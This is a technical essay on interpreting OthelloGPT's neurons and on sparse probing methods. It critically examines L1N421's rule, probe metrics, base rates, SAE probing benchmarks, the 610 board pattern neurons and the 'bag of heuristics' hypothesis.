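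The neuron pushes the wrong way in at least seven of 44 firings. The count could be higher, because the author's list of exceptions covers only B4 and C4. If C4 closes the line, D4 can be either colour, but the neuron pushes it towards "theirs" either way.

The network tests whether a square is filled, even though what matters is who owns it, probably because attention can detect almost at once whether anyone has played on a square, whereas the disc's colour depends on every capture since. A layer 1 neuron has little reliable information about colour, and "filled" is a usable substitute. In 37 of the 44 games where both squares were filled, both were "theirs".

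### How the network checks that B4 is filled

In game 11, L0N260 fires as usual and pushes L1N421 to fire, but a second layer 0 neuron, L0N377, pushes harder in the opposite direction. L0N377 fires in exactly the five of the 50 games in which A4 comes before B4.

L0N377 receives much the same input from the embedding in games 0 and 11, so the difference must come from attention. Three of the layer's eight heads, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, are responsible (the first digit is the layer and the second is the head). The amount of attention these heads give each earlier position hardly varies from game to game, but the moves at those positions do. When one of those moves is B4, the heads carry a large negative signal from its position into L0N377.

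When B4 is already filled, the three heads keep L0N377 off, so L1N421 can fire. Without that signal, as when B4 is empty, L0N377 fires and suppresses L1N421.

L0N377 is probably not the only thing suppressing L1N421. Between game 0 and game 11, L1N421's input from the layer 0 MLP, through which L0N377 acts, falls by 1.70. But its input directly from the layer 0 attention heads also falls, by 1.30, and the author did not trace this second drop. Some of it may be unrelated to B4, since the two positions come from different games and different stages of play.

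There is much less evidence for the condition on C4. C4 was the empty square in only one of the 50 games, and L1N421 not firing in one game is compatible with many other conditions. L0N377 did not fire in that game either, and the author did not look for what kept L1N421 from firing.

### What later layers do with a wrong push

For the seven games in which L1N421 fired wrongly, the author tracked the probe's reading through the layers, counting a square as decided once the probability of "mine" or "theirs" passed 0.8. The reading was eventually correct in all seven games. In six, it became correct only after layer 3 or 4, often after one or two layers in which the square was undecided. In the seventh, it was correct after layer 1.

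The case study interprets this as the misfire delaying the right answer. That is plausible, but the study gives no comparable figures for games in which the neuron fired correctly. In two of the seven games, a square was already decoded as "theirs" after layer 0, before L1N421 had acted, and became undecided after layer 1. Other components in layer 1 must have outweighed the neuron's effect. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* warns that such rules partly operate in parallel, so describing one as correcting another isn't always accurate.

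### Three rules that the neuron nearly follows

The counts from the 50 games, restricted to moves where a player takes A4, are enough to score how well each candidate rule describes when L1N421 fires.

| Candidate rule | Games that fit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last move was A4 | 44 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| The last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are now "theirs" | 43 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
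| The last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are filled | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The neuron would have to follow the second rule for its updates to B4 and C4 to always be right. It doesn't follow that rule, yet the rule has an F1 score of 0.91. Anyone who started from that rule and accepted any score above 0.9 would have concluded that L1N421 detects a fact about the colours on the board.

Only certain games can expose the mistake. If 14% of games contain a misfire, as in this sample, five randomly chosen games have a 47% chance of containing none. A test set made up of games in which A4 captures down the column would never contain one. The mistake is also easy to leave out when describing the neuron. Singh and colleagues cite L1N421 as an example of a neuron that follows an explicit logical rule. They give the rule correctly but do not mention the seven games in which it gives the wrong answer.

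The third rule's perfect score also deserves some caution. Fifty games contain about 3,000 positions, but the last move was A4 in only 50 of them. The author also used the same games to refine and check the rule. A new set of games, chosen to include many with C4 empty, would be a better test.

It is also unclear how typical the neuron is. The author conjectures that OthelloGPT computes the board by adding up very many similar rules, but leaves the conjecture for later work. Singh and colleagues describe layers 0 to 4 as building the board in a more distributed way. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), Jim Maar first traced another layer 1 neuron in a similar way and generalised a family of rules from it, but that family failed a wider ablation test.

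The case study reports no ablation or patching of L1N421, L0N377 or the three heads. Its evidence comes from weights, activations and direct attribution, which don't show whether removing L1N421 would make the model's board or its choice of moves any worse. The effect might be small, because L1N1845 and L1N865 push the same way. If the refined rule is right, setting L1N421 to zero when a player takes A4 should weaken the "theirs" reading of B4 and C4 in the 37 games where the neuron is right, and should help the model reach the correct board sooner in the seven where it is wrong.

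## Sparse probing, as developed on language models

The searches that led to L5N1393 and L1N421 each followed one change through one game. This kind of tracing can find a neuron that follows a rule, but it doesn't show how many others do. In sparse probing, the researcher names a feature and then searches a whole layer for the few neurons that best predict it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) developed the method on language models, and most of its known weaknesses were also found in work on language.

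### From a labelled feature to k neurons

The method needs a set of inputs with a yes-or-no label for one feature, such as "this text is French". The researcher runs the model on every input and records the activations of a layer's neurons. A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. An ordinary linear probe may use everything in the layer, whereas a k-sparse probe may give a non-zero weight to at most k neurons. If y is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", a and w are the lists of activations and weights, and the classifier is a logistic one, training minimises

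the average of log(1 + exp(−y (w · a + b))), with at most k non-zero entries in w.

Each term is near zero when the classifier is confidently right and grows as the classifier becomes confidently wrong. At k = 1, the classifier is a threshold on one neuron's activation.

The difficulty lies in choosing the neurons. A layer of 2,048 neurons, the size in both OthelloGPT and the smallest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, contains about 1.4 billion different sets of three. They describe several ways to choose, including these:

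- Difference of means: take each neuron's average activation on the "yes" inputs, subtract its average on the "no" inputs, and keep the k neurons with the largest absolute differences.
- Mutual information: estimate how much a neuron's activation reduces the uncertainty about the label, and keep the top k.
- L1 penalty: train a probe on all the neurons with an extra cost proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. This cost drives many weights to zero. Keep the k largest.
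- Exact optimisation: use a cutting-plane algorithm, which rules out sets of neurons in bulk until it can prove that no remaining set has a lower loss.
- Adaptive thresholding: train a probe on many neurons, drop those with the smallest weights, retrain on the rest, and repeat until k remain.

Whichever method selects the k neurons, a new logistic classifier is then trained on those neurons alone and scored by F1 on held-out inputs. Gurnee and colleagues compared most of these methods across all their models and features, using the best layer each time.

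| How the neurons are chosen | F1 at k = 1 | F1 at k = 8 | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Exact optimisation | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The simplest method performs as well as any other at k = 1 and only slightly worse than the best at k = 8. A single random neuron already gets an F1 score of 0.57, so zero is the wrong baseline. Exact optimisation guarantees less than its name suggests, because Gurnee and colleagues ran the algorithm on only the 50 neurons with the largest differences of means and stopped it after a minute, a limit it often reached at larger k.

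The choice of "no" examples can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Suppose the feature is "this is a politician's name". If all the "no" examples are names of other people, a neuron that responds to anything political will pass. If they are random words, a neuron that responds to any person's name will do nearly as well as one that responds only to politicians' names.

### How F1 changes with k

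Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 features in seven models of the Pythia family, made by the research group EleutherAI. The models have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and between 12,288 and 524,288 neurons. The features range from programming languages and parts of speech to the occupations of people named in a text. For each feature, they reduced k from 256 to 1 and recorded how F1 changed.

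If the model has a neuron dedicated to the feature, F1 is already high at k = 1 and more neurons add little. If the information is spread across many neurons, F1 starts low and rises as k increases. In an extreme case, on a dataset of true and false factual statements, performance kept improving until k was about 1,024 and accuracy reached 90%. Gurnee and colleagues doubt that even this probe found a feature for falsehood. They think it detected a pattern of activity that accompanies any unexpected ending.

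A climbing curve can come from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of them. It can also come from a feature made of simpler ones. "Is an athlete" might be a union of separate neurons for baseball players, footballers and so on. "Is a living female soccer player" might be the conjunction of three neurons, one for each condition. Neurons in a union seldom fire together, which distinguishes them from neurons in superposition. This test doesn't work for a conjunction, because all its neurons fire together when the feature is present.

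### A neuron for French and several for "social security"

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to a particular language. They took proceedings of the European Parliament in nine languages, averaged each neuron's activation over a passage, and trained probes to predict the passage's language from these averages. In the 70-million-parameter model, they found a neuron that was active almost only on French text. Averaging over a passage can't distinguish a neuron that responds to French in general from one that responds only to French nouns, so they also recorded the neuron's activation on each token.

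They then set the neuron to zero throughout every passage. The model's loss rose by 8% on average on French passages and hardly changed on the others. This is a large effect for one neuron out of 12,288. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

The 8% is good evidence that the small model depends on the neuron. The lack of harm to other languages is weaker evidence, because the neuron's activation is already close to zero outside French, so setting it to zero there can change very little. The ablation also did not settle exactly what the neuron detects. The neuron also fires on French names in non-French text, and Gurnee and colleagues say that it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron responds to only one feature.

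Their second case concerns 21 compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors", which mean something different from their separate words. For each term, the dataset had 2,000 short passages ending in the term, 4,000 in which something else followed the first word, and 4,000 in which something else preceded the second. A neuron that detects only "social" or only "security" cannot reliably distinguish the full term from the other passages, but Gurnee and colleagues found many single neurons that did so almost perfectly.

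These seemingly dedicated neurons fired on many unrelated phrases when the researchers tested them on a much wider range of text. One neuron in the smallest model responds to "prime factors" and also to "International Coven", the beginning of "International Covenant". Three neurons in the same layer respond to "social security", and each also responds to many other things. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens observed.

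Suppose, as a simplification, that each of the three neurons activates at 1 on "social security" and on a hundred other phrases, and that no other phrase activates more than one of them. The sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else, so a threshold of 2 identifies the term. This scheme suits phrases because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so two phrases never activate the same neuron at the same token.

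F1 at k = 1 was therefore nearly perfect for features that no single neuron represented. The curve looked like that of a dedicated neuron only because the dataset left out nearly all the other inputs that made the neuron fire.

### The same neuron at different base rates

Leaving out most of the negatives also makes a feature look more common than it is, which inflates precision. Suppose a board pattern is present in 200 of 10,000 positions, and a neuron fires at 99% of those (198) and at 1% of the rest (98). Its accuracy is 99%, but about a third of its firings are false alarms, so its precision is 198/296, or about 0.67. Its F1 score is about 0.80.

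In general, if the pattern has base rate π and the neuron has recall R and fires at a share f of positions without the pattern, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π) f).

With R = 0.99 and f = 0.01 throughout, the score depends heavily on the base rate:

| Positions with the pattern | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 2% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.2% | 0.17 | 0.28 |

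Gurnee and colleagues used datasets in which between 11% and 50% of the examples were positive. In training, they gave the two classes equal total weight, which favours recall over precision when positives are the minority. They report that one neuron scored above 0.95 as a detector of titles in scientific papers, even though titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the sampled negatives to affect the score.

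### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

A probe with enough parameters can learn a task that the model never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on the internal representations of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

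A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between these scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer. The extra 0.1 points of accuracy therefore gave no reason to prefer the more complex probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, still presents selectivity as the baseline for interpreting a probe's accuracy.

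*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks with random labels are not a fair comparison, because the best possible model for one is a pure memoriser, so the task has little in common with natural language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using a probe, which penalises the probe's complexity.

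In reply to the original worry about probes, Gurnee and colleagues argue that a sparse probe has too little capacity to memorise much. This is convincing at k = 1, where the classifier has one weight and one constant, but less so as k grows. Suppose the sixty possible last moves in OthelloGPT are labelled at random, thirty "yes" and thirty "no". A probe that uses the layer 0 neurons marking the thirty "yes" moves should solve this meaningless task perfectly.

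### Good probes and poor rankings

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) object to the common practice of using the same probe to rank neurons by importance and to evaluate that ranking. If the probe scores well using only the top k neurons, the reason may be a good classifier, a good ranking or both.

Antverg and Belinkov separated the effect of the neuron ranking from that of the classifier by pairing each of several rankings with two kinds of classifier, over 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in multilingual BERT. They also tried random rankings and each ranking in reverse, with the supposedly least useful neurons first. The expected order, with every proper ranking ahead of the random one and the random one ahead of every reversed one, held for both classifiers in only about half of the combinations.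 In others, one classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with the ranking made for it.

At k = 1 this problem largely disappears, because the researcher can fit a threshold to every neuron in the layer and sort the neurons by their scores, without a separate ranking method. A neuron may still carry information that the model does not use. Antverg and Belinkov also examined this gap and found that ranking by difference of means, which did not excel in the probing tests, usually picked out neurons with more influence on the model's output.

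Their interventions also suggest caution in interpreting ablations that change nothing. They chose 50 of the 768 units in an early layer for grammatical gender in Spanish. Setting these units to zero produced errors in 1% of predictions, and none of the errors was a change of gender. When they shifted the same units towards the average for the other gender, errors rose to 49%, and 37% of all predictions were the right word in the wrong gender. The shift was up to eight times the difference between the two genders' averages, though, so it may have pushed the model into states it never reaches by itself.

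### False candidates among thousands of neurons

When thousands of neurons are tested, some will match a feature by luck. Suppose none of OthelloGPT's 16,384 neurons carries any information about a feature, and a researcher tests each on 400 positions, half of them with the feature. Accuracy would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the best neuron would score about 60% if the neurons were independent. On a fresh set of positions, that neuron would score about 50%. If the original test used 40,000 positions, the best neuron would score only about 51%.

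More data doesn't help when a neuron tracks a different feature that often occurs with the labelled one. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) searched the smallest Pythia model for neurons that detect German, using 10,000 activations on German text and 10,000 on English for each neuron. At some point during training, 229 neurons reached an F1 score of at least 0.85. Because all the negative examples were English, a neuron that responds to any language other than English would also qualify.

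Quirke and colleagues ablated each of the 229 neurons by fixing it at its average activation on English text. Most of these ablations did not noticeably change the loss in either language. The best match for German text, neuron 669 in layer 3, had an F1 score of 0.97, and ablating it in the finished model raised the loss on German by more than 10%. This neuron matched German text closely before the model depended on it much. Its F1 score had reached 0.9 by the 13th saved training checkpoint, but at the 20th the same ablation raised the loss by only 0.4%.

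### Sparse probes in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often apply sparse probing to features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has extracted from a model's activations. An SAE is a network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. The benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025) includes k-sparse probing among its tests. *Feature Hedging* (2025) mainly uses k = 1, which it describes as finding the single SAE feature that best classifies a concept and measuring that feature's accuracy.

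*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested probes built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features on 113 datasets. It compared logistic regression on selected SAE features with five standard classifiers that used the model's activations directly. The SAE probes won on only 2.2% of the datasets. They gave no consistent advantage when training data were scarce, when labels were noisy, or when the share of positives varied from 5% to 95%. Pooling SAE features over all the tokens in a text raised the win rate to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could combine tokens too.

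Some of their best single features were clearly false candidates. A feature that responds to strings of numbers helped pick out headlines from the Obama administration. Another, which fires mainly on punctuation, distinguished human-written from machine-written text because the machine's passages more often ended in a full stop. A feature for "living room" scored 0.99 on English test sentences and 0.64 on French ones. Each score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one. It doesn't depend on the base rate, so the neuron in the example above would score about 0.99 even if five-sixths of its firings were false.

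SAEs with largely random features can also score well on sparse probing. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while holding some of their parts at or near random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that with the standard *SAEBench* test at k = 1, two single runs had to differ by about 0.035 before the difference was reliable. A variant with 113 datasets instead of five reduced this threshold to 0.004 and was the most reliable metric he audited, although it was still poor at separating similar SAEs.

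Researchers still use the method, often with stronger comparisons. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares probes on selected SAE features with ordinary linear probes and with probes that weigh the tokens of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses k = 1, 20 and 100 and compares the results with those from the full activation vector and from 20 random features. It also selects features again within each training fold, so the examples used to tune a probe play no part in choosing its features.

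### One neuron and one board pattern

Kantamneni and colleagues suggest testing probes on models trained on board games, where researchers know the true features. In Othello, each move gives one activation per neuron, so researchers don't need to average over a passage. For each pattern and neuron, they pick a threshold on one set of games and compute F1 on another. Lin and colleagues used such single-neuron classifiers on OthelloGPT.

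Exact labels don't remove the problem of correlated features. With 960 possible patterns and 16,384 neurons, there are nearly 16 million pairs to test, and the states of neighbouring squares are far from independent. L1N421, for example, scores 0.91 on a rule that it doesn't follow. The remedy is to include near misses among the negatives, as Gurnee and colleagues did for compound terms. For the diagonal that makes C0 legal, the three conditions are that C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, so the near misses would be positions that meet exactly two of them. A neuron that fires when any two conditions hold would wrongly fire on these positions. Measuring how often a neuron's firing is misleading still requires positions at their natural frequency.

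Game stage is another possible confound, since some patterns are more common early in the game and others late. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models by shuffling labels among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning. In Othello, one could shuffle a pattern's labels among boards with the same move number. A neuron that only tracks the move number would score about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

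Each probe should target a single pattern, because "C0 is legal" is a union of sixteen patterns. Suppose, for simplicity, that only four patterns make C0 legal, that they are equally common and never overlap, and that the layer has a perfect neuron for each. A probe for "C0 is legal" would have perfect precision at every k up to four, but its recall would be only 0.25 at k = 1. Its F1 would rise from 0.40 to 0.67, 0.86 and 1.00 as k went from one to four. This curve could be mistaken for evidence of superposition, although each neuron has only one meaning. A separate probe for each pattern would have an F1 of 1.00 at k = 1.

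A perfect score at k = 3 can mislead in the opposite direction, because the probe may be computing the AND itself. If three neurons separately detect "C0 is empty", "D1 is theirs" and "E2 is mine", a classifier that adds their activations and applies a threshold will identify the diagonal perfectly, even though no neuron has computed the AND. At k = 1 the probe can't combine conditions, so a neuron that classifies the near misses correctly must either compute the AND or receive the result from an earlier layer.

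Superposition of the kind found for "social security" may be less useful for board patterns, because a board usually contains several patterns at once, while two phrases can't end at the same token. Neurons that each responded to many patterns would therefore often receive conflicting signals. Patterns of different lengths that start on the same square and run in the same direction are exceptions, because at most one can be present. For example, the three-square diagonal from C0 needs E2 to be mine, and the longer ones need it to be theirs. A neuron that covered all of them would have high recall but low precision for any one length, and a search that scored each length separately could miss it.

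## The 610 neurons that match board patterns

Lin and colleagues searched the whole network for neurons like L5N1393. Nanda had noticed that in one game the layer 5 MLP strongly affected three neighbouring squares, which led Lin and colleagues to ask whether MLP neurons indicate that a board pattern is present. They compared each neuron's firing with the patterns on 60,000 boards, about as many as in a thousand complete games. They found 610 neurons whose firing matched a pattern with an F1 score above 0.99.

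### Scoring a neuron on several patterns

A neuron that responds to several patterns scores poorly when tested on each one separately, even if it fires only when one of them is present. Suppose a neuron fires exactly when the diagonal from C0 towards H5 makes C0 legal. Four patterns on that diagonal can do this, with lengths of three to six squares. If they occur in 1,000, 300, 80 and 20 positions respectively, the neuron fires in all 1,400. Its precision for the three-square pattern is then 0.71 and its F1 score is 0.83. For the six-square pattern, its F1 score is 0.03.

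Lin and colleagues therefore measured precision on the union of a neuron's patterns, counting a firing as correct if any of them was present. They measured recall separately for each pattern, because recall on the union can hide a complete failure on a rare pattern. If the neuron above never fired on the six-square pattern, it would still fire on 1,380 of the 1,400 positions, and its F1 score on the union would be 0.993, high enough to pass the test and be wrongly counted as detecting that pattern.

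The post gives neither the activation threshold nor the recall that each pattern required. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, a paper that shares two authors with the post, describe a procedure that may be similar. They set the threshold at a fraction of a unit's maximum activation, try ten fractions from 0 to 0.9 and keep the best, which is usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2. (Their units are features of sparse autoencoders, not neurons.)

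The union score also needs the filter described earlier, which keeps only neurons whose patterns all make the same square legal and so removes always-active neurons. Lin and colleagues call the remaining neurons "board pattern neurons".

A neuron that fires whenever C0 is legal, for any reason, would also pass this filter, because it would perfectly classify the union of C0's sixteen patterns. Such a neuron might compute the whole OR by itself, or it might respond to the high logit that earlier layers have already given C0. Such a response might also explain part of L5N1393's input. The post shows two neurons with their patterns but doesn't report how many patterns a typical pattern neuron covers, so it is unclear how many of the 610 detect a particular line rather than legality in general.

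A score of 0.99 is still hard to reach if the boards come from ordinary games, where most positions lack any given pattern. If a neuron's patterns are present in 2% of positions, then even a neuron that fires at all of them must fire at fewer than about one in 2,400 of the others. Ordinary games also contain many positions that almost match a pattern, so a neuron for the C0 diagonal that fired whether or not the condition on E2 was met would score below 0.99. L5N1393 would probably also fall short on the three-square diagonal, because Nanda found it switched off in many positions with the pattern.

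### How many of the patterns the neurons cover

The 610 neurons are 3.7% of the network's MLP neurons, or about ten for each of the sixty playable squares. Each square has 15 to 18 patterns. Lin and colleagues report that pattern neurons in layers 4, 5 and 6 alone classify 75.2% of all patterns at the 0.99 level. That is more than 700 patterns, so some neurons must cover more than one.

The true coverage may be higher than 75.2%, because the post doesn't specify whether "all patterns" means the full 1,036 or only the 960 that can make a move legal. If it means 1,036, then 75.2% is 779 patterns, or 81% of the 960.

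When Lin and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.9 and dropped the restriction to neurons for a single square, coverage rose to 90.6%. This is much weaker evidence, since L1N421 passes the lower threshold for a rule it doesn't follow. Dropping the restriction may also have readmitted the always-active neurons, any one of which would "cover" every pattern in the sample. Coverage below 100% doesn't rule this out, because patterns that never occur in the sample would still count as uncovered.

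Rare patterns are a problem at either level. A line of six opposing discs between two corners, for example, seldom appears in a random game. If a pattern turns up five times in 60,000 boards, a neuron that detects it only 60% of the time has an 8% chance of detecting all five. With many rare patterns and thousands of neurons, some neurons will match a pattern by chance. The F1 score on the union does little to expose these false matches, because adding one rare pattern barely changes it.

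In Lin and colleagues' figures, coverage is the share of patterns for which at least one neuron scores above a threshold. Karvonen and colleagues instead define it as the best F1 score that any unit achieves for each feature, averaged over all the features they look for. If the best scores for three patterns were 1.00, 0.95 and 0.85, coverage would be 0.93 by Karvonen and colleagues' definition. By Lin and colleagues' definition, it would be one third with a threshold of 0.99 and two thirds with a threshold of 0.9. A pattern that Lin and colleagues count as uncovered may therefore still have a neuron that detects it fairly well.

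### Removing the neurons one at a time

According to Lin and colleagues, these neurons also have high direct attribution to the logit of the move that their patterns make legal. To test whether the model uses them, the researchers ablated each pattern neuron individually on games that contained any of its patterns, and recorded the change in the probability of its target square and of every other token. There were few pattern neurons in layers 0 to 2. In layers 3 to 6, ablation changed the target square's probability by −1.5% on average, and that of the other squares by 0.03%. Lin and colleagues conclude that pattern neurons mainly promote legal moves on their squares, although they state this only for layers 3 to 5 and don't explain why they leave out layer 6. In layer 7, ablation had the opposite effect.

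It is unclear from the post whether −1.5% is a relative change or a change in percentage points. If a move starts at 12.5%, as in a position with eight legal moves, a relative change would lower it to 12.3%, while a drop of 1.5 percentage points would lower it to 11%.

The second number suggests that the unit is percentage points. Probabilities must add up to 100%, so if the target loses 1.5 points, the other 59 squares gain an average of 0.025 points each, which rounds to 0.03. Relative changes fit the numbers much less well. If a move at 12.5% lost 1.5% of its probability and the others shared the gain in proportion, each would rise by about 0.2% of its value.

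But if this reading is right, the 0.03% is no evidence that the effect is specific to the target square. The average change for the other squares follows from the change for the target, whatever the neuron does. If removing a neuron lowered its target by 1.5 points and another legal move by 5, and the remaining squares gained 6.5 in total, the average change for all squares other than the target would still be 0.025 points. The average size of the changes, ignoring their sign, would have been more informative, as would the control described earlier, in which a different pattern makes the target legal.

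Even a 1.5-point effect is small for neurons that match their patterns almost perfectly. One reason may be that several patterns often make the same move legal. Lin and colleagues required at least one of the neuron's patterns to be present, but they don't report excluding positions where the square was also legal along another line. In those positions, other neurons would keep the move's probability up.

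Several neurons can also detect the same pattern. A drop in a move's probability from 12.5% to 11% corresponds to a fall of about 0.15 in its logit. If four neurons each contributed that much and their effects added up, removing all four would lower the probability to about 7.4%. Singh and colleagues later ablated all the neurons they had identified for a pattern at once. The move's probability fell by 5.7 points on average when that pattern made it legal, compared with 3.1 when a different pattern did. They selected the neurons differently, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable, but we would expect a larger effect if several neurons detect the same pattern.

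The average might also hide large differences between neurons. If a tenth of them each lowered their target by 15 points and the rest did nothing, the mean would again be 1.5. The post refers only to "games", so it is unclear whether Lin and colleagues averaged over whole games or only over the moves at which a pattern was present. Averaging over whole games would include many moves at which the neuron was off and removing it could hardly change anything.

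### Clock neurons and squares that are almost legal

Lin and colleagues found that the activity of some neurons that affect the choice of move depends more on the move number than on which moves the players have made. They called these clock neurons. One example, neuron 18 in layer 0, fires in a particular phase of the game. Clock neurons seem to get their information from the positional encoding, a vector that the network adds to each token to mark its place in the sequence.

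The move number helps predict which moves are legal. Corners and edges are rarely legal early in a random game and more often legal later, except perhaps in the last few moves, when nearly every square is full. According to one comment on the post, the top left corner can't be played in the first five moves. A neuron that fires late in the game and raises the corners' logits would therefore improve the model's predictions without using information about any disc.

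Lin and colleagues suggest that clock neurons work in this way, but they did not ablate them and say that how the model uses them is not yet understood. Nanda and colleagues observed that the model finds the right set of late moves before it has worked out the board. If Lin and colleagues are right, clock neurons may be among the simpler clues that let it do so.

A second clue came from applying the unembedding vectors to the residual stream after each layer, which gives the logits the model would produce if it stopped there. The logits for legal moves rose gradually through the layers, and those for illegal moves fell. Among the illegal moves, empty squares next to a disc tended to have higher logits than squares with no neighbouring disc. Lin and colleagues suspect the model has learned that a legal move needs an occupied neighbour, a condition that is necessary but far from sufficient.

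The higher scores next to discs are also compatible with a model that applies the exact rule to an imperfect representation of the board. If the model has the colour of one disc wrong, or hasn't yet computed it, the rule may classify a square beside that disc as legal, but a square with no neighbouring disc can't be legal whatever the colours are.

### A bag of heuristics

Based on this evidence, Lin and colleagues' best guess is that OthelloGPT computes the board by adding up the results of many independent rules, each concerned with a small part of it. They call this a bag of heuristics, where a heuristic is a rule that is usually but not always right. They conclude that the model probably doesn't use a single short algorithm.

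L1N421 is their clearest example. Its rule sometimes gives the wrong colours, and it doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. They also tracked the probe's reading of every square from layer to layer, and found that the model's estimate of a square's state often rose and fell several times in layers 0 to 4. One would expect this if rules that are each sometimes wrong pushed the estimate in different directions, but a probe that fits the early layers poorly might also produce such readings.

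The description "bag of heuristics" fits the pattern neurons less well. The rule "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, so C0 is legal" never fails in Othello. If the 610 neurons detect such patterns, they implement pieces of the exact rule, and any mistakes come from errors in the board state they receive as input or from an imperfect threshold. They are a "bag" in that each works on its own square, but "heuristic" describes L1N421 and the clock neurons much better.

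Lin and colleagues present the post as an interim report and say they can't rule out a succinct algorithm running alongside the heuristics. *Othello* may also be unusually easy for a network of this size. Karvonen and colleagues use a chess model with the same architecture that predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, although chess has a vastly larger game tree. OthelloGPT may therefore have enough spare capacity to memorise many local rules, where a smaller network would need a more compact method. There is also some evidence against the hypothesis. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes its negative result as mild evidence that individual neurons don't perform interpretable rules, but notes that it tested only a very specific set.

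The hypothesis might explain why the model makes errors. Lin and colleagues suggest that the 0.01% of top-ranked moves that Li and colleagues found to be illegal may come from rare positions that the learned rules handle badly, and they propose studying those errors. At that rate, 60,000 positions would yield only about six illegal moves. Sampling moves from the model's whole distribution, as Cao and colleagues did, should yield about 120. If the hypothesis is right, the errors should be concentrated where the board contains unusual patterns or where rules like L1N421's misfire. Errors are weak evidence for the hypothesis on their own, because a network that had learned a compact algorithm could also execute it imprecisely.

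### Whether a transformer could do it more compactly

A reader replying to the post questioned whether the network had a better option. The obvious algorithm, updating the board after every move, takes up to sixty sequential steps, but OthelloGPT has only eight layers and can't reuse the boards it has already finished. No single component can therefore work out which discs each move flips, because it would need its own earlier results as input. The early layers can pass forward only partly computed results, such as a guess that is probably right.

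According to the reply, a program can apply a rule everywhere on the board by running the same few lines in a loop, but a transformer has to check all the squares within one pass. Even a general rule would therefore need a separate copy of the check for each place where the pattern can occur. It isn't obvious that this would take fewer resources than learning each case separately.

The argument is convincing for legal moves. The hand-built neuron from the beginning can be extended to longer lines by adding conditions and adjusting the bias, so 960 such neurons, less than half of one layer, could detect every pattern that makes a move legal. If the network represents the board accurately, a large set of separate detectors is a good way to apply the rule exactly, and finding them doesn't show that training failed to produce a more elegant solution.

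Another reader compared the network to a compiled program. The code for checking legal moves might be a few nested loops, but the processor runs a long series of local checks, and if those checks ran in parallel, they would look like unrelated computations. The reader also borrowed a distinction from circuit complexity, the study of what networks of simple logical operations can compute. A family of circuits, one for each input size, is called uniform if a single program can generate all of them. By analogy, a list of neuron rules would amount to an algorithm if a short description could generate the list.

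OthelloGPT's board-building and legal-move stages may differ on this test. All 960 patterns have the same form, an empty square followed by a run of opposing discs and then one's own disc. If the network had one detector for each pattern, its legal-move stage would be a parallel version of a short algorithm. The actual neurons group patterns in ways that may have no short description, and the published coverage figures aren't enough to tell whether one exists. The board-building stage seems less uniform because L1N421's rule doesn't apply to other squares, but this evidence comes from only one neuron.

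The comments also discuss what would happen if a transformer received the board as an image, with one patch per square. One reader raised the question, and another guessed that the transformer would learn an exact algorithm, because it would no longer have to reconstruct up to sixty moves in a few layers. Testing this could separate the effect of limited depth from a general preference for heuristics. If the transformer still relied on rules that are only usually right, limited depth could not be the main reason.

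## Last-layer neurons whose removal makes a legal move more likely

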